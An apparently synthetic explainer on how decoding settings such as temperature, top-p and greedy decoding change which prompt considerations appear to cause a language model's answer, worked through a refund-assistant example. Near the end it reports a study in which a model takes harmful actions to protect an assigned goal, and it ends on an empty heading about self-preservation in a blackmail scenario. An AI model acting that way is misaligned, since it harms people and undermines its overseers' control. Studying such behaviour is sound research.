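# Decoding Temperature and What Counts as a Language Model's Reason

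## What are decoding settings, and what is a claim about a model's reasons?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a score for every piece that could come next, and a separate decoding rule uses those scores to choose one. The rule has settings, of which temperature is the best known, and the same model can give different answers to the same prompt under different settings. People who build and test these models also make claims about why a model gave the answer it did, such as that it refused because the request looked dangerous, or agreed because the user sounded upset. A claim like this is a reason attribution, which identifies some consideration in the model's input as what led to the model's output. People usually make such claims without mentioning the decoding rule, but sometimes a claim is true under one rule and false under another.

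A shop might use a language model to read customers' refund requests and answer "Approve" or "Refuse". Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the return period has ended and mentions a recent death in the family. The obvious way to find out whether the death made a difference to the answer is to run the model on the message with and without the sentence about the death.

Suppose the operator has set the assistant to always give its top-scoring answer. It refuses without the sentence and approves with it, so the sentence seems decisive. If the operator instead has the assistant draw answers at random according to their probabilities, and runs each version of the message a thousand times, adding the sentence raises approvals from slightly under half of the runs to slightly over half, a difference of about one run in twenty.

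The pattern reverses for another customer, who has an expensive item and made a much later request. The top-scoring answer is "Refuse" with or without the bereavement, so the bereavement looks irrelevant. Under random draws, though, the bereavement raises approvals from fewer than one run in a hundred to more than one in three. The operator did not change the model for either customer, and its scores were the same under both rules.

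### From scores to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial whose running example happens to be a customer-support agent that handles refunds. For the next position in the text, the model computes one raw score per token, called a logit. It does so by comparing a list of numbers that stands for the token with a list that summarises all the text so far:

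z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here w_i belongs to token i and stays fixed once training ends, b_i is a fixed offset, and h changes with the context. The bereavement affects the decision through h. A sentence near the start of the message changes h at the end, which raises or lowers the logit of "Approve". Hydari and Iqbal emphasise that the same weights and the same input, under the same numerical conditions, give the same logits. Any randomness normally enters after the logits are computed.

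Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Suppose the assistant's vocabulary had only three tokens, "Refuse", "Approve" and "Escalate" (pass the case to a human), with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

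| Token | Logit | exp(z/1) | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/0.5) | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| Approve | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| Escalate | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.000 | 62.99 | 1.000 |

At T = 1, "Refuse" is 2.7 times as likely as "Approve"; at T = 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely. Temperature changes the ratio between the tokens' probabilities but keeps their order, so no temperature can make "Approve" more likely than "Refuse".

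Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. It is the limit that sampling approaches as T shrinks towards zero. T can't actually be zero, because the formula would then divide by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software offering a "temperature 0" option usually switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding instead. They add that when tokens tie exactly, the mathematical limit splits the probability evenly between them, while the software typically picks the one with the lowest number in the vocabulary. Commercial servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the logits very slightly, enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. So even at temperature zero, a closely balanced refund case may come out differently when it is run again.

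Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token, with longer pieces for more likely tokens. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw, while greedy decoding takes the longest piece without a throw. In software, the dart is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, "Refuse" occupies the line from 0 to 0.665 and "Approve" from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.7 yields "Approve".

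The seed is the starting value for the generator that produces these numbers. With the same seed and everything else equal, a run repeats exactly. Changing the temperature can still change the output when the seed is fixed. At T = 0.5, the piece for "Refuse" grows to 0.867, so the same draw of 0.7 now yields "Refuse".

Most systems also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing. The case for doing so goes back to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), in which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that searching for the most probable continuation gave bland text that fell into loops, while sampling from the full distribution gave text that drifted into gibberish. They blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues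 objected that no single k suits every context, because the number of suitable next words can range from one or two to hundreds. They proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Cut-offs and temperature interact. Set p to 0.8 in the three-token example. At T = 1, "Refuse" alone falls short of 0.8, so "Approve" stays in, with a rescaled probability of 0.269. At T = 0.5, "Refuse" reaches 0.867 and everything else drops out, so the system answers "Refuse" every time even though it is nominally sampling. This assumes that temperature is applied before the cut-off, which is the usual order. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a sampler as applying temperature, top-k and top-p in turn, and gives 0.6, 20 and 0.95 as the recommended values when the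 Qwen3 models reason. Since the temperature alone doesn't fully describe how an answer was chosen, "decoding setting" means the whole rule, including cut-offs.

Developers choose the values of these settings mostly by trial and error. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes the search for a good temperature as ad hoc experimentation for each application. Developers outside the company that makes a model cannot always change the settings. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which ignores them. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* notes that support for such parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. One developer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set gpt-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 and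 got an error message because the model accepted only the default, 1.

After the decoder picks a token, the system appends it to the text and the model computes new logits for the longer text, so an early draw changes the context for everything after it. This matters most for models that write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text before the answer, which the decoding rule also produces token by token. In Luo and Chen's tests on mathematics, science and programming problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of about 10,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Hydari and Iqbal caution against reading too much into the variety of such traces, since two runs may reason differently only because the draws differed, without any hidden search through alternatives inside the network.

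### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

"Why did the assistant approve?" can be a question about different kinds of reason. Philosophers of human action distinguish these kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the standard terms. A justifying reason (usually called "normative") counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acted on. An explanatory reason explains the action, whether or not it favoured the action or guided anyone.

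The encyclopedia's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so there is no fact of infidelity to count in favour of anything. Her supposed infidelity still motivates him, but a different fact explains the killing, which is that he believes she was unfaithful.

The same distinctions apply to refunds. If the shop's policy makes allowances for bereaved customers, a death in the family is a justifying reason to approve, even if the assistant ignores it. If the customer invented the death, it doesn't justify approval, but the sentence about it may still have influenced the model's output. The draw of 0.7 helps explain why one run approved the refund, but it doesn't count in favour of approving, and no one would offer it as the assistant's reason.

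Reason attributions concern motivation, so a good justification in the prompt and a matching output are not enough to join the two with "because". Donald Davidson made the same point about people in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, he wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in the lecture notes of Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone might have two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. Davidson held that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents this as his central argument for treating explanation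 by reasons as a form of causal explanation.

For Davidson, the causes were beliefs and desires, and whether language models have any is disputed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys positions that range from calling talk of a model's beliefs and desires a category error to taking it literally. Here "reason" is used in a thinner sense that leaves this dispute open. When we call the bereavement the assistant's reason for approving the refund, we claim that the mention of it, as a point in favour of a refund, led the model to produce that output.

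### Taking the consideration away

If motivating reasons are causes, we can test for one by removing the consideration, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. For people this is mostly a thought experiment, since nobody can rerun a person's decision with one consideration removed. But anyone with access to a language model can delete the sentence that states the consideration and run the prompt again.

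One of the test's known weaknesses is that it can miss a reason when there is a back-up. Suppose the customer also reports that the item arrived broken, and either the bereavement or the damage would be enough for approval. The assistant still approves if only one of these facts is deleted, whichever it is. Taken at face value, this result means that neither fact was a reason for the approval, although at least one of them presumably was.

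The test can also err in the other direction, because a cause need not be a reason. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the loosening, but he never chose to let go. Something similar could happen in the shop. If its software trims long messages, the extra sentence about a death might push the purchase date off the end, and the assistant might approve the request because the trimmed message no longer shows that it is late. Removing the sentence would then change the answer, even though bereavement had nothing to do with the approval. A tester can guard against this particular error by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length.

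A consideration can carry some weight and still be outweighed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the early riser may recall that the noise will also disturb a second, very considerate neighbour, give this some weight, and hoover anyway. She does not act for that consideration, though it arguably guides her in some sense. The case of the customer with the expensive item is similar. The bereavement raises the probability of "Approve", but "Refuse" remains more probable, so greedy decoding still selects it. A test based only on the final answer would therefore miss the bereavement's effect.

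Sampling adds a difficulty with no good parallel in the philosophers' examples. The test is whether the output changes, but under sampling the output can change between two runs on the identical message, so comparing one run with the bereavement to one without it shows very little. A tester has to compare rates over many runs, or read the probabilities directly where the system makes them available. The result is then a quantity rather than a yes or no. This quantity is the probability effect, which is how much the consideration changes the chance of an answer. Millière and Buckner report a related problem in work on measuring a model's confidence. One method is to put the same question to the model repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, and Keeling and Street object that the count depends partly on the temperature the user has chosen.

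## How can a consideration decide the answer at one temperature and hardly matter at another?

For each refund customer, the margin, m, is the logit of "Approve" minus the logit of "Refuse" when the message doesn't mention the bereavement. The shift, d, is how much the sentence about the bereavement adds to that margin. In the near-tie case, where the customer's request was only slightly late, m = -0.1 and d = +0.2. In the large-shift case, where the customer has the expensive item, m = -5 and d = +4.5.

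Under greedy decoding, the assistant approves when the margin is positive and refuses when it is negative. Adding the bereavement therefore flips the answer only if m and m + d have opposite signs. In the near-tie case, the margin goes from -0.1 to +0.1, so the answer flips. In the large-shift case, it goes from -5 to -0.5. That shift is more than twenty times as large, but the margin stays negative, so the assistant still refuses.

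For sampling, suppose that "Approve" and "Refuse" are the only two tokens, with logits a and r. The softmax then simplifies:

P(Approve) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(r/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(-m/T)) = s(m/T)

The middle step divides top and bottom by exp(a/T), which leaves only the difference a - r, the margin. The function s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. Adding the bereavement replaces m with m + d, so:

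probability effect = s((m + d)/T) - s(m/T)

The table gives the chance of "Approve" without and with the bereavement, and the effect in percentage points.

| Decoding | Near-tie, without | Near-tie, with | Effect | Large-shift, without | Large-shift, with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Refuse | Approve | flip | Refuse | Refuse | no flip |
| T = 0.1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7 |
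| T = 0.5 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 | under 0.1% | 26.9% | 26.9 |
| T = 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5.0 | 0.7% | 37.8% | 37.1 |
| T = 2 | 48.75% | 51.25% | 2.5 | 7.6% | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| T = 10 | 49.75% | 50.25% | 0.5 | 37.8% | 48.8% | 11.0 |

The bereavement has a far larger effect in the near-tie customer's case than in the other customer's at T = 0.1, and the reverse is true at T = 1. The two effects are equal, at about 16 points each, just above T = 0.3.

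The shape of the logistic curve explains the swap. The curve is steep around zero and nearly flat far from it, and dividing by a small T moves both margins further from zero. In the near-tie case, the margins lie on opposite sides of zero, so lowering the temperature moves them towards opposite ends of the curve and the effect grows towards 100 points. In the large-shift case, both margins lie on the same side. A low temperature moves both into the flat part, where "Approve" is almost impossible with or without the bereavement. A very high temperature brings both close to zero, where the probability of "Approve" is near 50% for every message. The effect is therefore greatest at an intermediate temperature, here about T = 1.4, where it reaches 38 points. Any other consideration that moves the margin without taking it to zero or past it also has its greatest effect at some intermediate temperature.

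The curve's steepest slope is one quarter, so a shift of d changes the probability by at most d/(4T). At T = 1, a shift of 0.2 changes it by at most 5 percentage points, even if the case was evenly balanced beforehand.

This reversal can happen at commonly recommended temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found that most vendor and software defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, although Mistral suggests 0.15 in its model cards. At T = 0.15, the near-tie effect is 32 points and the large-shift effect is 3. At T = 0.6, they are 8 and 30. Two shops with identical logits could therefore each follow a published recommendation and disagree about which customer's bereavement made the bigger difference.

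### Measuring the effect in log-odds

Probability is not the only scale available. The odds of "Approve" are its probability divided by the probability of "Refuse", and the logarithm of the odds is simply m/T. With the bereavement it becomes (m + d)/T, so the difference is:

log-odds effect = d/T

A consideration's effect on the log-odds does not depend on the margin. The near-tie effect is 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.1 at T = 2, while the large-shift effect is 4.5 and 2.25. The large-shift effect is 22.5 times as large at every temperature above zero, so the two considerations keep the same rank on this scale. Greedy decoding is the exception, because an option that is certain or impossible has infinite log-odds.

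Luo and Chen use the same arithmetic in DoubtLess, a method that shortens a large model's reasoning by adding a correction to its logits. The correction is a smaller model's logits when told to be brief, minus its logits when told to be thorough, multiplied by a chosen strength. The sampler divides the whole sum by T, so at their temperature of 0.6, the strength of 5 they chose becomes about 8.3.

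Dividing the margin by T also limits what anyone can learn from counting answers. If 37.8% of runs approve, the margin could be -0.5 at T = 1 or -1 at T = 2. Statisticians who model people's choices, such as how to travel to work, use the same formula with a "scale" in place of 1/T. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that they can estimate only the products of the scale and the coefficients from the data, not the scale itself. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a language model choosing between two symbols, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the model's confidence. A customer who doesn't know the temperature of a shop's assistant can therefore estimate how two considerations compare on the log-odds scale, but not how much either one shifts the margin.

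Researchers who study the inside of networks have also had to choose between these scales. In activation patching, they replace some of a network's internal values with values saved from a run on a different prompt, and measure how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two measures on GPT-2 XL, an older model, as it recalled facts about a named subject. Corrupting the prompt by swapping in another subject gave the last token of the subject's name 4.33 times the effect of what it was compared with when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit differences. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which effect was larger depended on the measure.

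*Forbidden Facts* (2023) argues for using log-odds in such work. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, a big change inside the network even though the probability rises by less than one point. This is a good argument when the question is what happened inside the model, but a weaker one when the question is what happened to the customer. If the customer with the expensive item started with a margin of -15 instead of -5, a shift of 4.5 would raise the chance of approval from 0.00003% to about 0.003%. The log-odds effect would be as large as before, but nobody would notice the difference in a thousand runs.

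Unlike final answers, logits can reveal a consideration even when another one backs it up. For the customer with both a bereavement and a broken item, deleting one leaves the greedy answer at "Approve", but the logit margin may still fall, say from 5 to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe something similar among the components of a network. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, but seemingly only in part. In one study they cite, the others made up for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, so the rest of the loss was still visible. If a back-up replaced the whole contribution, the logits wouldn't reveal it either.

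### Answers with more than one wording

The d/T result assumes one token per answer, but real assistants can open a refusal in several ways. Suppose "Approve" has one opening token with a logit of 1.0, while a refusal can start with "Refuse", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", each with a logit of 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so the assistant approves. Under sampling at T = 1, approval has a weight of exp(1.0) = 2.72 and the refusals have a combined weight of 3 × exp(0.5) = 4.95, so the assistant refuses about 65% of the time.

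In this example, temperature changes which answer is more common, even though it cannot change which of two candidates for the next token is more likely. Refusals make up 29% of runs at T = 0.25 and 52% at T = 0.5, and they become the majority at about T = 0.46.

Choice theory has a well-known version of this problem, which Betancourt works through in *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026). Commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and then the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. A model that keeps the ratio of car drivers to blue bus riders fixed, as the softmax does when their scores don't change, must predict that the red bus will draw commuters from both. If half the commuters drove before, it predicts that only a third will drive now, even though the red bus offers drivers nothing new. Extra wordings of a refusal draw probability away from "Approve" in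 the same way, unless the language model gives each wording a lower score to compensate.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, raised the problem for language models on multiple-choice questions. If the listed answer is "computer", some of its probability may go to "PC", and a wrong option can come out ahead. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which this can't matter: the unlisted wordings together must have less probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. In the refund example, a tester might list only "Approve" and "Refuse". At T = 1 they have 35.5% and 21.5%, a gap of 14 points, while the two unlisted refusals together have 43%. The condition fails, and comparing only the listed tokens gives the wrong answer. At T = 0.25 the gap is 61.5 points and the unlisted refusals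 have 19%, so the condition is met. Whether the tester can safely ignore the other wordings therefore also depends on the temperature.

The constant ratio of log-odds effects survives if a consideration moves every wording of an answer by the same amount. Otherwise it fails. Keep the same four logits, and suppose that one sentence in the message raises "Approve" by 0.3, while another lowers "Unfortunately" from 0.5 to -1.5 and leaves the other refusals alone. Their effects on the log-odds of approval are:

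| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence that raises "Approve" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sentence that lowers "Unfortunately" | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The ranking now changes with temperature even on the scale meant to prevent this. At low temperatures, lowering the score of one refusal wording hardly matters, because the other two refusals keep their full scores.

An effect can even change direction with temperature. Suppose that without the bereavement "Approve" has a logit of 0 and "Refuse" has -1, with all other replies negligible. The bereavement lowers "Refuse" to -2 but brings in two further replies, passing the case to a human and asking for proof, also at -2. At T = 1 the chance of approval falls from 73% to 71%, but at T = 0.5 it rises from 88% to 95%. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), a paper on a different family of text generators, explains that such reversals occur because the closest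 competitor matters most when decoding sharpens the distribution, while all the competitors count when decoding flattens it. Here the bereavement weakens the closest competitor but adds two more. A tester at T = 1 would therefore report that mentioning the death counted slightly against the customer, while a tester at T = 0.5 would report that it helped.

Answers that take several tokens bring a further complication. The sampler applies temperature separately at each step, so the probability of the whole answer at one temperature doesn't determine its probability at another. *Surprise Masking* gives the exact relation in an appendix. In slightly simplified notation, *Surprise Masking* (2026) has:

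log P_T(answer) = (1/T) log P_1(answer) - Σ_i log Z_T(i)

Here Z_T(i) is the sum of the T = 1 probabilities of all the tokens available at step i, each raised to the power 1/T. It depends on how probable each of the other tokens is at that step, which can't be worked out from the answer's probability alone.

For example, suppose the assistant replies in two tokens. The first is "Refund" or "Please" (a request for more details), and "Refund" is followed by "refused" or "granted". At T = 1 without the bereavement, "Refund" has probability 0.6, and "refused" has probability 0.6 after "Refund". With the bereavement, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4.

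| | Without bereavement | With bereavement |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund refused" at T = 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| "Refund refused" at T = 0.5 | 0.692 × 0.692 = 48% | 0.988 × 0.308 = 30% |
| Greedy reply | "Refund refused" | "Refund granted" |

At T = 1, the bereavement has no effect on the chance of a refusal. At T = 0.5, it lowers that chance by about 18 percentage points, and under greedy decoding it changes the answer from a refusal to a refund. A chain of thought has thousands of such steps instead of two.

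Ansari (2026) had to handle both complications in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which measures how language models choose when asked for a random number. The method adds the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, and recomputes every step at each temperature. Ansari warns that scoring only one spelling gives a plausible but wrong figure, and that the error doesn't show in the output.

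### Cut-offs

Top-p sampling creates a different problem, because it can hide an effect completely. With two tokens, suppose the bereavement raises "Approve" from 0.7% to 4% at T = 1, a shift of about 1.8 in log-odds. Without a cut-off, a thousand runs would give about 7 approvals without the bereavement and about 40 with it. If top-p is 0.95, the sampler drops "Approve" in both conditions, because "Refuse" alone has more than 95% of the probability (99.3% without the bereavement and 96% with it). The model then refuses in every run, and the log-odds can't be compared because "Approve" has a probability of zero in both conditions.

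The cut-off creates a second threshold, like the one in greedy decoding but at a different margin. At T = 1, "Approve" can be sampled only when its margin is above about -2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. A slightly larger shift, to 5.1%, would have raised approvals from none to about 51 in a thousand.

Raising the temperature can restore the lost effect if the software applies temperature before the cut-off. At T = 2 the same two margins give "Approve" 7.6% and 17%. "Refuse" is below 95% both times, so the cut-off keeps "Approve", and the bereavement makes a difference of about 9 points. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, report that three widely used packages, HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies the cut-off first. In llama.cpp's order, top-p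 removes "Approve" because of its T = 1 probability, and no temperature can restore it. La Rosa points out that the order doesn't affect top-k, which depends only on ranking. In La Rosa's own tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at ordinary temperatures. But accuracy averaged over many questions can easily stay that steady while a few answers near the threshold appear or vanish.

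Results near any threshold are also hard to reproduce. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats. The most likely number was the same on both machines in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other 8, a rounding difference had reversed a near-tie, so greedy decoding could produce one number every time on one machine and a different number every time on the other. Top-p results also varied by machine. For one small model at T = 0.7, all 30 numbers were possible on both machines without a cut-off, but a top-p of 0.95 left 5 on one machine and 11 on the other.

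The two-token picture is less realistic at high temperatures, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of other tokens. Suppose 100,000 of them each sit 15 logits below the leading token. Their combined weight is about 3% of the leader's at T = 1 and about 55 times the leader's at T = 2. Top-p sampling removes few of these tokens if temperature is applied first. Roush and colleagues measured how many tokens a top-p of 0.9 kept at each step across ten models, and the median rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. Some models deteriorate at lower temperatures. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of the thirteen models that La Rosa tested without a cut-off lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, mainly because they rambled until they reached the length limit or never stated an answer. The bottom rows of the first table therefore describe an assistant restricted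 to its two permitted words. If it could write anything, the ratio of "Approve" to "Refuse" at the first token would still follow the formula at T = 2, but most replies might start with neither word.

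## What changes when the model reasons at length before it answers?

The margin compares "Approve" with "Refuse" at the position where the assistant writes its answer. If the assistant reasons first, the logits at that position depend on its reasoning, which differs from run to run under sampling. One run may dwell on the customer's circumstances and arrive at the answer with a margin of +3, while another works through the returns policy and arrives with -4. The same message therefore has many margins, one for each chain of thought the model might write, and the chance of approval is an average over them:

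P(Approve) = Σ_r P(r) × P(Approve | r)

Here r stands for one possible chain of thought. The bereavement can change the result by making some chains more common, by changing how often approval follows a given chain, or both. Temperature affects all of these probabilities.

### An opening that settles the answer

Suppose the assistant's reasoning can open in two ways. Runs with a customer-centred opening, which starts from the customer's situation, end in approval 90% of the time. Runs with a policy-centred opening, which starts from the return deadline, end in approval 10% of the time. At T = 1, mentioning the bereavement raises the chance of a customer-centred opening from 45% to 55% and changes nothing else. The approval rate then rises from 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 46% to 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54%.

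If the opening and the answer are one token each, the effect at other settings is easy to work out.

| Decoding | Approval without bereavement | Approval with bereavement | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Refuse | Approve | flip |
| T = 0.5 | 40.3% | 59.7% | 19.3 |
| T = 1 | 46% | 54% | 8 |
| T = 2 | 48.75% | 51.25% | 2.5 |

Under greedy decoding, the bereavement changes the assistant's response from an argument about the deadline that ends in refusal to an argument about the customer's loss that ends in approval. Under sampling at T = 1, however, 45% of runs open with customer-centred reasoning even without a bereavement, so comparing only the two greedy transcripts could overstate how much the bereavement changes the assistant's reasoning.

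The d/T rule for log-odds fails here too. The effect on the log-odds of approval is 0.32 at T = 1, so the rule predicts 0.64 at T = 0.5 and 0.16 at T = 2. The actual figures are 0.78 and 0.10, because temperature also changes how closely the answer follows the opening.

In this example the bereavement affects the answer only by changing the reasoning before it. The margin is 2.2 after a customer-centred opening and -2.2 after a policy-centred one, whether or not the message mentions a death. A tester who pasted the same opening into both versions of the prompt and compared the answer token's logits would therefore find no shift, even though the bereavement causes the whole 8-point difference.

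Researchers sometimes use a one-token choice as a stand-in for longer behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a series of conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by taking a harmful action. They presented the same conflicts as a choice between two answer letters, as a written scenario, and as a simulated mailbox that the model had to search with software tools. When the model picked an option and then had to act on it, the logits for its one-token choice predicted the action almost perfectly. In the simulated environments, however, harmful actions were rare mainly because many runs never reached either outcome, not because the model refused.

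Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate of harmful actions into two factors: the share of runs that settle the conflict, and the share of those runs that settle it harmfully. The same split is useful for refunds. If the bereavement raises approvals from 30% to 40%, the assistant may be approving more of the cases it decides, or it may just be leaving fewer cases undecided. A margin between "Approve" and "Refuse" leaves out undecided cases.

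### Low temperature and the most probable text

Lowering the temperature can make a model less likely to produce its most probable complete response. Suppose the reasoning starts with either token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. B has only one continuation, so the complete text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 and is the most probable. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose A more often, which makes that text less likely.

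A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which raises A from 60% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts instead lowers A to 18%, because the ten texts that start with A have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.4² = 0.16 for the one that starts with B. If every text starting with A approves the refund and the one starting with B refuses it, lowering the temperature makes approval more likely, while squaring the probabilities of complete texts makes it less likely. Greedy decoding always produces an approval, even though the most probable text is a refusal.

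Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that these two kinds of sharpening differ, and describe the belief that they are the same as a common misconception. With α = 1/T, the weights that they give to a token are:

temperature: (Σ p(text))^α

whole-text sharpening: Σ p(text)^α

Both sums run over the complete texts that could follow from choosing the token. Temperature adds the probabilities and then raises the total to a power, so one likely continuation counts the same as many unlikely ones with the same total. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature does at each token and whole-text sharpening does once, over all complete texts.

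Whole-text sharpening can also be used for decoding. Nobody can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpening by repeatedly regenerating a response from a random point onward and accepting or rejecting each new version according to its relative probability. On mathematics, programming and science questions, models using this method without reinforcement learning were nearly as accurate as versions trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate.

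The choice of rule can also change which considerations appear to matter. Suppose that A had only one continuation without the bereavement, and that the bereavement splits it into ten without changing A's probability. At a temperature of 0.5, approval stays at 69%. Under whole-text sharpening with α = 2, it falls from 69% to 18%, because there are now more ways to approve and each is improbable. A low temperature therefore does not give access to the reasoning that is most likely overall under the model.

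### Where outcomes diverge

In the opening example, a single choice determines most of what follows. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for such choices in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), testing GPT-3.5, an older model, on seven kinds of task. They first generated one response, for instance by greedy decoding. At each token, they found the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, substituted each one, and generated 30 continuations from it. They called a token a forking token if the mix of final answers changed abruptly there.

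In two examples, greedy decoding committed the model to a wrong answer that sampling from the start would not have favoured. One question involved an American actress born on a certain date. The most common answer among 300 complete sampled responses was Robin Tunney, which was correct, but the greedy response named Mia Sara at the 34th token, and nearly every continuation from there gave that answer. In an arithmetic problem, most sampled responses gave the correct answer, 21, but the greedy response ended with 3,528. One of the forks in that problem was between an opening bracket and the word "by" as the next token.

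Forks are much more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses when the model had to join the last letters of several names, in 27% to 43% of responses to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in none when it had to track whether a coin was heads up. Many changes in the letter task came only as the model wrote out its answer, so they don't show that the reasoning changed direction. Many of the clearest forks occurred at tokens with high probabilities, so forks were not simply improbable tokens that led the model astray.

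With 30 continuations, a true rate of 50% can easily be measured as 35% or 65%, which makes small forks hard to distinguish from chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with eight billion parameters, using 200 continuations for each of 100 questions and 1,000 for some questions. Most of the apparent movement disappeared as the number of continuations grew, leaving long stable stretches with a few sharp forks. They generated the original response greedily and the continuations at T = 1, so their curves show what sampling would do after a greedy start. For the refund assistant, reliably detecting the 8-point effect in the table would take about 600 runs of each version of the message.

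Models trained to reason at length often go back and correct themselves, which could make single tokens less decisive. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore studied whole sentences. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences per solution. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers, counting only replacements with a clearly different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations.

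In one problem the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply from there. A common alternative test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, missed the effect of that sentence entirely, because the model had not yet done the calculation the sentence led to.

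In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar suspect that a reasoning model is much more likely than an ordinary one to reverse a mistake. If so, a sentence can be prominent in a transcript but have little influence, because the model would have reached or abandoned the same idea anyway. The method can detect influence only where outcomes vary, and under greedy decoding every continuation from the same point would be identical. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and they sampled at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95.

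### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

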